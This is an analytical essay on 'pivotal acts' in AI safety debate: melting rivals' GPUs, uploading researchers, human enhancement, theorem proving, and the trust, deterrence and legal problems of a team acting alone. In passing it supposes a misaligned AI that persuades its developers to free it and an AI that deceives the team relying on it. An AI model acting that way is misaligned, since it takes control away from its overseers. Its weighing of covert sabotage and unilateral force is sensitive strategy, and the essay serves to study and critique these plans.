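The best argument for the raid, which Reiter credits to Jeremy Tamsett, is that Iraq still had no bomb by 1991. Without the reactor it had to enrich uranium, which proved very difficult. Reiter answers that Iraq also hadn't solved other problems, such as how to shape the explosives that set off a bomb, so it would have had no weapon by 1991 even with the reactor.

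Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and found that the raid had mixed effects. It triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The estimates range from a delay of 15 years to no delay, or even an acceleration, because they depend on what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone.

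In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 policy brief from International Security, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more reason to, so an attack may make it hurry. If AI chips are similar, melting GPUs may not hold off dangerous AI for long, because the United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea are all advanced.

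Destroying AI hardware differs from these cases in several ways, some of which suggest the delay would be longer. Stuxnet broke about a tenth of the centrifuges in one plant, whereas the machines would melt nearly every AI chip in the world. Iraq could increase its spending 25-fold because its original programme was small. Nobody could increase AI investment that much, because it is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost one per cent of world economic output.

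Other differences make the act look worse. Iraq depended on France for its reactor, and France declined to rebuild it. The countries that would lose most of their AI chips include the ones that design and make them. A decade without new chips would also hurt an AI developer less than a decade without a reactor hurt Iraq if better software kept reducing the number of chips needed, because a bomb needed about as much plutonium in 1991 as in 1981.

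Better software would also make an AI programme easier to hide, because it would need fewer chips. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents needed 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, so a million would need about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces. If the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, a programme that initially needed a million would need about 4,100 after five years. Those would use less than five megawatts, roughly what 3,600 American homes use. Iraq had far more to conceal when it hid its programme after the raid.

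Motives might also change. Most AI developers today want to sell products, and some might give up after losing their hardware. But governments would have a stronger reason to race, as the critic warned in 2022.

### Pressure from inside the team

Writing about air strikes, Braut-Hegghammer asks, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" For a pivotal act, the usual answer is that the team would use the time to work out how to build a more powerful AI safely. The forum post *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (originally titled *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*) argues that the team might not wait long enough, even if every rival had disappeared.

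The scenario in the post is almost ideal for the team. A group of people who have artificially increased their own intelligence build a limited AI, which uploads them and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. The AI keeps them sane and guarantees that its successor will have the goal they choose. They can take as long as they like to choose it. A majority of them can vote to launch the successor or to take away a member's right to vote.

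Then the newest and most intelligent members discover that the latest round of improvement has changed their values. If the others find out, they may vote to exclude them. The newest members can still influence the successor if they launch it soon, so they persuade the rest to adopt a popular plan that nobody has examined properly. They know the plan might have a hidden flaw, but they consider losing control the greater risk.

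This could happen without uploads or any change in values. In the post's second example, an ordinary population needs a two-thirds majority to launch the successor. Supporters of one plan have that majority, but it shrinks every year, so they launch before they lose it.

A hidden flaw in an AI's goal could be disastrous. The post's example is Parliamentarian CEV, a proposal for an AI that would act on a compromise between what different people would want on reflection. According to the post, the proposal gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and nobody noticed this for years. The author wants people to start examining such goals now, because there may be no time after a pivotal act.

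Most of the replies were about terminology. John Wentworth objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time is not pivotal. Martin Randall answered that it can be, and cited Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, who might still fail. Another commenter added that people may not be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

The author agreed with Randall about the definition but changed the title because calling the AI's launch a pivotal act implied that it was good. The argument was meant to hold even if the launch was a terrible mistake. The author then offered a clearer example, in which the UN Security Council authorises an AI that stops all unauthorised projects and saves humanity from almost certain extinction. Political pressure then forces people to choose the successor's goal quickly, and one of the proposed plans would cause humanity to die out gradually.

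None of this shows that internal pressure is likely. The author acknowledges that each added detail makes a story less probable, but says one plausible story is enough to refute the claim that there will certainly be time later. That is a fair response to that claim, but a team deciding whether to act would want to know how likely that pressure is.

The team could also try to prevent itself from launching a successor too early. The limited AI in the first story launches a successor whenever a majority votes for it. If it refused every request for fifty years, the newest members would gain nothing by rushing. However, the founders would have to set the fifty-year period before knowing how long the work would take. They would also have to make the AI ignore them even if they later had a good reason to change their minds, and such an AI is not very corrigible.

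A team that had only melted the GPUs would be under much more pressure than the people in the post. It would have no uploads and no guarantee that its next AI would have the intended goals, and its members would grow old, quarrel and leave. If it had also destroyed the factories, it might have two or three years before a rival caught up. Anyone on the team who thought the next AI was nearly safe enough would have a strong argument for launching it before the rival was ready.

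## Is there a smaller or safer technical act?

Melting every GPU would take machines that work in the open world, a team that survives the reaction, and a way to make the interruption last. An act that needed only a weak AI would be far better, because nobody would have to align the AI. Yudkowsky says no such act exists.

### The argument against weak acts

*AGI Ruin* sets three requirements for a "pivotal weak act." The AI must be weak enough to be passively safe. The act must still keep every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It must also be something people can't already do, since otherwise there would be no need to wait for AI.

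Yudkowsky thinks these requirements conflict. People can't stop careless developers now, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people opposing them. Stopping them would take a system that can do things its operators were nowhere near working out for themselves. He thinks any such system could kill everybody if its design failed, and compares it to a nuclear core that melts down without constant control. Weaker proposals wouldn't stop these developers. His example is having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which might improve public debate but wouldn't keep anyone from training a more powerful model.

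An AI can be both superhuman and passively safe if its field is narrow enough. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any group of people could by hand, and it is about as safe as software gets. It is a counterexample to one commenter's argument that any AI weak enough to be safe without alignment can't do anything that a committed group of humans couldn't do. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also depends on the claim that stopping every rival is never a narrow task. The GPU-melting example supports that claim, since it involves a great deal besides chemistry, but one example doesn't show that the claim holds for every such act.

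The argument also assumes that someone has to overpower careless developers. If an AI found a way of training safe systems that was cheaper than the unsafe way, those developers would adopt it to save money. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that finding such a method also takes a dangerous level of intelligence. Another commenter suggested sealing an AI inside a computer and having it write an alignment textbook, as good as ten outstanding mathematicians could produce in twenty years, for human experts to check. This would work if some level of intelligence is high enough to write the book but too low to fool the experts. But a textbook is partly meant to persuade, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about designs that merely look good applies to it.

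Speed might also let an AI do something people can't do in time. An AI that did twenty years of ordinary engineering in one year wouldn't need any ideas beyond human reach. But it's hard to name a job of this kind that would stop everyone. An emergency shutdown system shared by governments might be one, but only if they agreed to install it.

*AGI Ruin* isn't consistent about how much it claims. It says of weak acts in one place that "nothing like that exists", and in another only that they "aren't known, and not for want of people looking for them". The blogger thezvi, in *On AGI Ruin*, makes the more modest claim that every known pivotal act requires a powerful AGI. The evidence supports only the modest claim, because Yudkowsky's reasoning makes a weak act seem unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

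How much a failed search should count depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone initially gives a 30 per cent chance that a weak act exists. If the searchers had a 50 per cent chance of finding it, their failure should lower this to about 18 per cent. If they had a 90 per cent chance, it should fall to about 4 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of the starting probability or the searchers' chance of success. Fairly few people have looked, and some of them may keep what they find to themselves.

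One good example would refute the strong claim. Someone would have to name the act, show that an AI with no dangerous abilities could do its part, and explain why rivals couldn't get around it.

### The act Yudkowsky hasn't published

Yudkowsky's unpublished act isn't such an example. An act can be easier to align than the GPU-melting swarm and still be hard to align, and he hasn't claimed that his is passively safe.

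In November 2021 a commenter asked him whether he would write about the act "in some deniable way" or whether the people who ought to know about it should ask him privately. The commenter also asked whether it had the same political problems as melting the GPUs.

Outsiders need answers to questions like these before they can give the act much weight. Readers found the problems with the GPU-melting example by examining it, but they haven't been able to examine the unpublished act. They also can't tell whether an AI that knows nothing about people could carry it out. There may be good reasons to keep the act secret, since a rival who knew the plan could prepare for it. But readers have learned only that one well-informed person believed in 2021 that something easier existed.

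### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

One public candidate is Arbital's case of the fifty uploaded researchers. In this case, a behaviorist genie can build molecular nanotechnology, and its operators tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The genie works out how to do this without simulating any whole human brain as a test.

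At 10,000 times normal speed, one day would give each uploaded researcher about 27 years. One year would give each 10,000 years, or 500,000 researcher-years in all. Even if a rival were only three months behind, each would have 2,500 years before the rival arrived.

All of that is thinking time, however. Experiments on ordinary computers wouldn't run any faster, so a one-second calculation would seem to the uploads to take nearly three hours, and a day-long training run would seem to take 27 years. They would get much further on alignment if it is mostly a problem of theory than if it depends on experiments. They would also be the same fifty people throughout, and could all settle on the same mistake.

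Unlike the swarm, the plan's machinery can stay in one building. The plan destroys nobody's property, and the people it affects most directly can volunteer. The AI never has to outwit a government, so this is probably the best candidate for an engineering-only AI.

But uploading the researchers doesn't stop anyone else from building powerful AI. A sceptic in a later discussion doubted that faster researchers would produce anything useful, and asked why everyone would follow their advice even if it was useful. People already have a completely effective safety strategy, the sceptic pointed out, which is not to build powerful AI, and they aren't following it. At best, the uploads' work would make some further pivotal act possible. That would meet Arbital's definition of a pivotal act, but not the narrower one used in most of the debate.

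The computing would also be a large project of its own. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, as many as a human brain has, using 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed for about five minutes of brain time. To reach 10,000 times normal speed, it would have to run 1.2 million times faster, and simulating fifty brains raises that factor to 60 million. If the number of GPUs rose in proportion, the operators would need about 840 billion. The Fudan model also had five to ten times fewer connections per neuron than a real brain.

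More chips might not help. At that speed, a millisecond of brain time lasts a ten-millionth of a second, in which light travels only 30 metres, so chips that had to exchange signals that often would have to sit very close together. The genie would probably have to invent a much better computer as well as a brain scanner, and a rival who got hold of the computer's design could use it to train AI.

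### How could the AI check a copied mind?

The operators need uploads that think like the original researchers, but the genie isn't allowed to know in any detail how people think. Arbital's *Faithful simulation*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, discusses how the genie might still check its work. An exact copy is out of reach because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences grow until two nearly identical brains behave differently. The genie therefore has to separate harmless differences from harmful ones. In Yudkowsky's example of a harmful difference, a small, consistent error in simulating serotonin, which carries signals between neurons, turns the upload into a psychopath.

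Yudkowsky would prefer the AI to test its brain simulation on single neurons, then on the connections between them, and to go no further than about two cortical columns, which are small blocks of tissue from the brain's outer layer. If these parts behave correctly, the whole brain may too. The more obvious test is to run millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each and compare them with real ones, but each run could be mindcrime.

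Small errors can add up even when every simulated connection passes its own test. If a million connections each release slightly too much or too little serotonin at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about a thousand times the typical error. If they all err in the same direction, the total is off by about a million times the typical error.

An AI could catch this by checking the average. If the consistent error is a hundredth of the ordinary variation between connections, tens of thousands of measurements would reveal it, and two columns contain more than enough connections for that. But the AI would first have to know that this quantity matters, and deciding what matters about a brain takes some idea of what people value in a mind.

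In the page's comments, a commenter suggested a contest between two equally capable AI systems, in which one builds the simulation and the other tries to tell its behaviour from the real thing. Yudkowsky found this promising but listed ways it could fail. Tests on columns might miss differences that give the whole brain an 80 per cent chance of schizophrenia. If the simulation ran fast enough to be useful, the second system might always find some difference, so good and bad uploads would both fail the test. The commenter added that, conversely, a bad simulation might contain a flaw that no equally capable system could find.

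People could do some of the checking themselves. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which reproduces only the brain's outputs. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. Operators could run the first upload at normal speed and ask it about things that only its old friends could confirm.

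That would catch crude failures, but it would provide little evidence about how an upload behaves after a thousand years of work. No human mind has lasted much more than a century, so there is nothing to compare it with.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Uploading is a long way off without help from a very capable AI. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has individually and simultaneously recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 cells in it, of which people have fully checked 104. The field also has no standard way to measure whether an emulation is faithful.

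Flies are the most advanced case. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head and feeding. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much of such a fly is based on assumptions. A 2024 model from Berkeley uses a map of 139,255 neurons to determine which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. It gives every neuron the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for each cell. When researchers tested the model's predictions on living flies, some were right and some were wrong. A human brain has over 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

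The larger simulations have similar gaps. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It shows that computers can handle a model of that size, but the model isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The scanners will measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the head, and Zanichelli and colleagues say such methods can't give the detail an emulation needs.

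Brain mapping is getting cheaper, though. An Asimov Press article puts the cost of a complete mouse brain map at about $100 million over five years, whereas a 2023 report estimated at least $7 billion for human proofreading alone. The article's author expects a human brain to run on a computer within a few decades.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue, considers a plan by the researcher known as davidad to upload a human brain before 2040. He discusses it with several others, including Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. Davidad would swell the tissue to 11 times its size in each direction so that ordinary light could show the details. A human brain and spinal cord would then fill about 1.9 cubic metres. Microscopes are so slow that imaging this volume in ten years would take 600,000 of them, which would cost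 $120 billion at $200,000 each.

A much faster X-ray method might cost only $3 billion, but it can't easily tell apart the many proteins that determine how a neuron responds. Davidad thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that these proteins will be an obstacle. The software might also fail to reproduce how connections change with learning, which would leave an upload unable to form new memories and therefore unable to do 27 years of research.

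On any of these schedules, AI better than people at most things would probably arrive before uploading. The Asimov Press article's author took up the subject mainly to reduce the dangers of AI, but is now less certain it will help because AI is advancing so fast. A genie with molecular nanotechnology could speed up uploading enormously, since it wouldn't need 600,000 microscopes, but it would hardly be a weak AI. Uploading might need less alignment work than the swarm but just as much engineering ability.

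The scans could also help people build unsafe AI. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that researchers work out how the brain's main parts compute and quickly use the methods in an AI with the wrong goals. The organisers of the 2023 dialogue wondered whether short timelines had made this worry irrelevant, because dangerous AI might arrive by another route anyway. That seems right as long as ordinary AI research continues. But if somebody had stopped that research, by melting the GPUs or otherwise, brain scans could become one of the main remaining routes to dangerous AI.

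### Making people smarter

Arbital also lists human intelligence enhancement as a potential pivotal act, provided that the smartest enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. An expensive treatment that adds about 5 IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart doesn't qualify. A widely used gene therapy that raised everyone's IQ to at least 120 is a borderline case.

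The best-known approach uses the thousands of genetic variants that each affect intelligence by a tiny amount. Parents using IVF can have a laboratory score several embryos, then choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. If the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten will be about 4.6 points above their average, and the best of a hundred about 7.5. That is roughly the gain that Arbital dismisses. Editing many variants at once could in principle raise intelligence much more, but nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up beyond the ordinary human range.

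It would also be slow. A child conceived in 2027 would be about 25 and starting a research career in 2053. That is far too late for Yudkowsky's window, even with the few extra years that destroying the chips and factories might add. Editing the genes of living adults would avoid the wait, but the treatment would have to reach billions of cells in a brain that has already developed, and it might not change much.

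Enhancement therefore makes more sense as a use for a long pause than as a way to get one. Yudkowsky and Soares, who support enhancement, present it in roughly this way. It also has commercial backers, including Herasight, an American company that began selling embryo scores for intelligence and other traits in 2025.

An engineering-only AI might help by designing the genetic edits, using statistics that link genes to test scores. But test scores don't measure caution or kindness, so whoever chose the edits would face a milder version of the problem of checking an upload. The enhanced people could also go to work for a careless developer.

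### Proving theorems

People can check an AI's proofs without trusting the AI, so mathematics seems like a good place to look for a weak act. But Arbital says that proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, would not be astronomically significant. It groups the proof with curing cancer, which would be wonderful but would not help solve the alignment problem.

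AI systems now do original mathematics, so this judgement applies to real systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a start-up whose system proved a conjecture in quantum computing. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and later improved the result twice. The start-up says that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the final version.

A system like this meets most of Yudkowsky's requirements for a weak act. It did something people hadn't managed to do, and they could check its answer without having to trust it. But the result doesn't make a rival's AI any safer or keep the rival from building it. The same would be true of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or many other theorems, so Arbital's judgement holds up for now.

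Some mathematics would have larger effects. A fast method for breaking the codes that protect the internet would give its owner enormous power, but it would be dangerous to publish and wouldn't disable any GPUs. A proof that a certain way of training AI always produces a safe system would be far more useful. But Lean can only check precisely written statements, and nobody has managed to define "safe" precisely for a powerful AI in the real world. If people could do that, a theorem-prover might be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that a weak AI can't help.

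Clark sees the quantum-computing result as a sign that mostly automated researchers are beginning to advance science faster than people can follow. If he is right, the system matters more than its theorem. A machine that can do research in quantum computing may soon be able to do research in AI, which would shorten the time available for finding any pivotal act.

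## What does a plan to act alone do to trust and legitimacy?

None of the acts discussed so far is possible yet, so for now only the plan to carry one out can affect anyone. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks such a plan is harmful in itself. He argued this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a forum post of 19 April 2022 about people who want a team with a safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. By force he means anything that violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. This includes melting GPUs, hacking competitors to destroy their data, and flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get them closed down.

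### Harm before the act

Critch argues that the team needs to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. He expects such people to distrust other institutions, which will then avoid working with them. Its members will also have trouble trusting each other. As the team grows and people leave for other jobs, a new employee with different opinions may start to look like somebody who will betray the plan. If the team ever gets a powerful technology, its members will want to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves.

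Former employees talk, so other AGI companies will find out about the plan. Critch expects them to fear for their physical safety and their property, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. They will also expect whoever wins to control the future and impose its own theory of AI safety. He thinks this will make them more desperate and less careful. In a follow-up two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he says these side effects alone might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it.

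If rivals fear the plan and hurry, even a careful team could decide to act sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team's AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the team acts today, and that six more months of safety work would cut this to 10 per cent. If there is a 15 per cent chance that a rival launches a fatal AI during those six months, the total risk from waiting is 15 per cent plus 10 per cent of the remaining 85, or 23.5 per cent, so the team should wait. But if the rivals have heard about the plan and their hurrying raises the 15 per cent to 25, the risk from waiting is 32.5 per cent. The team should then act at once, even though its AI is three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as it would be after six more months of work.

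A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 list worried that somebody who had read so much about burning all GPUs might try it with an AI that was neither aligned nor powerful enough, and cause catastrophic damage. The commenter also thought the talk encouraged a race, because any developer that doesn't get AGI first has to expect somebody else to burn its GPUs. Yudkowsky's disclaimer doesn't do much about this, since a reader who agrees with him that drastic action is needed may try a different target just as unprepared.

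The plan could also make a team easier to fool. One of Critch's readers expected a misaligned AI to ask to be freed so it could stop all the bad AI companies, and a team that already wants to stop them would probably be easy to persuade. Another reader answered that an AI able to argue about world strategy is either far too capable to be safe or already so well aligned that the developers can take their time. An engineering-only AI has an advantage here because it shouldn't be able to argue for its freedom this way. However, most of the harm Critch describes comes from what people intend to do with the AI. Rivals can't tell from outside what an engineering-only AI has been kept from learning, so they have as much reason to fear it as any other AI.

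### Is the argument for acting alone a fallacy?

Critch says dozens of people had told him that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware. They argued that if those projects continued, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI that would cause human extinction.

He accepts the premise, except that he would say "the world" lets the other projects continue, not "the group". This matters because the conclusion follows only if the group has to do everything itself. Long before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders could then help to regulate AI, and nobody would have to stop the other projects by force at the last minute.

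Some of Critch's readers denied that this was a fallacy. They said that people who want to act alone have considered governments and expect them to do nothing. One wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The argument as Critch states it is a fallacy, because it has no premise about what outsiders will do. But its supporters can repair it by adding that nobody else will stop the other projects in time. Critch and these readers then disagree about whether that premise is true, which is a political question.

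He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. His example is a non-nuclear device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, which is much better than explosives. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to use it, partly because their own AI might be deceiving them.

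John Wentworth, another safety researcher, complained that *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* lists the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting governments to act together, which he considers far greater. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act as if nothing led up to it, when any project capable of it would frighten other laboratories and institutions for years beforehand. Wentworth still wanted the comparison, and he is right that listing a plan's problems doesn't show that it is worse than the alternative. But a fair comparison has to count the harm from every team that adopts the plan, because even teams that never get the chance to act create fear and distrust.

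Critch's predictions about hiring and distrust are plausible guesses about how organisations behave, but there is little evidence for them. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AGI laboratories to shut each other down, and many more who joked about it so ambiguously that outsiders might not realise they were joking. But he also reports that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to hold this view, so he couldn't point to a laboratory that had adopted the plan and suffered for it.

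### Taking the chance if it arises

The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act isn't necessarily a good idea, but he thought that a developer that happens to become able to carry one out perhaps should. By then, it knows that its AI can destroy every competing project, so rivals are probably close behind. It also knows that existing regulation has failed, since regulation didn't stop it from getting this far.

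Alexander therefore suggested a norm that good people who stumble into this position should take the opportunity. He doubted that the norm would speed up a race, because bad people will seize power whatever the norm is, and good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. He shared the concern that a team might act before it was sure of its AI, but he thought ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could handle this. He asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be systematically biased.

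When any member of a group can act for everyone, the most optimistic member decides, so the group is biased toward acting even if every individual team is unbiased. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. If acting would be a mistake and each of six developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 minus 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 47 per cent. The same arithmetic makes six AGI developers more dangerous than one, so anyone who finds it a convincing reason to stop the other five should also worry about letting each of the six decide to stop the others.

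Alexander's division of people into good and bad is also harder to apply than he suggests, because developers may disagree about who is good. He admits that the division is simplistic but doesn't think a more realistic account would change much. Such a disagreement would change a lot. An American laboratory and a Chinese one might each sincerely consider itself good and the other dangerous, and each would then have to race. Even two laboratories in the same city might distrust each other's safety methods enough to race.

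The norm also fits the GPU-melting swarm poorly, because nobody could end up with one by accident. Building the machines in secret would take months or years, so a team ready to release them would have intended to for a long time. Alexander's distinction makes more sense for an act that needs little preparation, such as a cyberattack by an AI that its developers had built for something else.

Another commenter thought Alexander didn't go far enough, and wanted AGI developers to plan around this possibility much earlier. The commenter argued that ruling out the strategy because it sounds extreme amounts to treating it as worse than human extinction. Nuclear deterrence also seemed bizarre at first, and people had to analyse it openly before they could tell whether it made sense. This is a good reason not to make the subject taboo, but a weaker reason for developers to adopt the strategy. The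 harms Critch describes come from a developer that might really carry it out, whereas an academic who writes about it doesn't alarm any developer's competitors.

### A virus that protects everyone

Some of Critch's readers compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. One reader mocked pivotal acts by imagining a campaigner who wants to ban this research and releases a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban it.

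Wentworth offered what he considered a better analogy, a harmless virus that makes everybody immune to all other viruses. He thought people obviously ought to release it if it worked as advertised. Getting it approved as a treatment would take at least a decade, and most people would probably not receive it for several decades, while viruses went on killing people. He suspected that most people who object to pivotal acts object because they sound like something a villain would do.

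The analogy is persuasive because the virus gives each person something valuable. Melting the GPUs instead takes something from their owners in return for protection that many of them don't think they need. Wentworth also asks his readers to assume that the technical problems are solved, but approval takes years partly because somebody has to find out whether they have been solved.

The oral polio vaccine is a similar case from real life. It contains a weakened live virus that can spread from vaccinated children to other people and immunise some of them. In places where few people have been vaccinated, it has occasionally circulated long enough to mutate and paralyse people. The vaccine has still prevented far more paralysis than it has caused, so in a way it supports Wentworth. But doctors tested it first, governments agreed to its use, and health officials could respond when they saw the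 harm, as they did in 2016 by withdrawing the component responsible for most of these outbreaks. A team that secretly released the virus, or a swarm of self-copying machines, would have had no trial beforehand and might have had no way to withdraw what it released.

The case for waiting is weak if the virus is certain to work, but a team carrying out a pivotal act would have only its own opinion that the machines work.

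### Would rivals slow down or hurry?

Critch predicts that a bid to control AI will frighten rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, agrees but treats the fear as useful. It argues that no major state can safely let another try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because the other state might succeed and dominate it, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Any state that makes an aggressive bid should therefore expect the others to sabotage it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

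The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference, such as cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could escalate to bombing data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make these steps clear in advance and build their data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The paper doesn't speak for any government, and no major power has publicly adopted the policy. But after the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, it is easy to believe that states would carry out such sabotage.

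Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat to make states hold back, while Critch expects fear to make developers take more risks. Both could happen. A state has little to gain from hurrying if it knows its rivals can see its project and disable it, but a lot to gain if it thinks it can finish before anyone notices.

The main criticisms of the paper concern the situation states would be in. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argued that the proposal doesn't yet meet the conditions for deterrence, partly because it is unclear what would trigger an attack. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or reliably set it back through sabotage. Nuclear deterrence is easier because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, while progress towards superintelligence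 may look like ordinary commercial research until quite late.

If these critics are right, states will fear sabotage but have no reliable reason to stop, which is close to what Critch predicts. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, rivals will try to wreck the team's project before it is ready. Neither outcome is good for a team that wants to act alone, unless it can keep the whole project secret.

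This weakens Critch's argument in one respect. States that fear any bid for superintelligence would fear the leading developer even if it planned only to sell a chatbot, so a plan to destroy rivals' hardware would account for only part of their fear. But the plan would also remove a way for rivals to protect themselves. Under the paper's proposal, a state can avoid sabotage by not making a bid for dominance, whereas the swarm would destroy a hospital's or university's GPUs however it behaved.

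### The law on the use of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. It doesn't bind a private company, but the company would break the criminal law of nearly every country where its machines destroyed property. If a government directed or controlled the team, the act would legally be the government's. Singapore would be legally responsible for the swarm if it had made the emergency pact that Yudkowsky imagined.

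A state can use force without killing anyone. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), in which international experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, treats an operation that physically damages objects as a use of force. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an "armed attack". Machines that melted the chips of companies, hospitals and armies in every country would be a far clearer case.

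The classification matters because Article 51 lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The countries whose chips had melted could therefore claim a right to respond with force. Could the team's government claim self-defence first, on the ground that somebody else's AI was about to kill its citizens?

Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself against an attack that is imminent but hasn't started. The traditional standard comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837, when British forces crossed the border and destroyed it. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." The threat from a rival that might build a dangerous AI in six months or three years falls far short of that standard.

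Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, favour a looser test, which also considers how likely and how serious the attack is and whether there will be another opportunity to prevent it. Yudkowsky's argument would come closer to meeting this test, since he expects everyone to die and thinks there will be little time to prevent it. But the test still requires somebody to be planning an attack, and a company that builds an AI it wrongly believes to be safe isn't planning one. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, and most of the countries that would lose their GPUs have no project that could build a dangerous AI.

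Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the closest precedent. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, because Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Israel had destroyed one reactor in one hostile country, so a state that destroyed computers everywhere would find it much harder to justify its actions.

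A state could legally destroy GPUs in other countries with authorisation from the UN Security Council, which can approve force against a threat to international peace. The United States and China would both have to withhold their vetoes. A government could also consent to the destruction of hardware on its own territory. Both routes require agreement from governments, which a team acting alone is trying to do without. The proposal to deter rivals through sabotage also faces legal problems, because the UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it.

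Someone who expects human extinction won't care much about breaking the law, and obeying a law would be a mistake if it left everyone dead. But the team can also use the law to predict how other governments are likely to describe what it has done, and what they will feel entitled to do in return.

### Legality, consent and accountability

Critch originally wrote about evidence that could support "legitimate" global regulation. A reader objected that the word conflates different complaints. Someone who calls a home-made COVID test illegitimate might mean that it doesn't work, that it is unsafe, or only that regulators haven't approved it. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback on the post and replaced the word with a phrase about "consensual actors".

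The same problem affects the word when people apply it to pivotal acts. An act is legal if the law permits it. It has consent if the people it affects have agreed to it, and it is accountable if somebody outside the team can demand explanations, correct mistakes and make the team stop. An act can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. If the Security Council authorised the destruction of every GPU, the act would be legal, but most owners would not have agreed to it. Fifty researchers could volunteer to be uploaded and then be accountable to nobody for what they did with their thousands of extra years.

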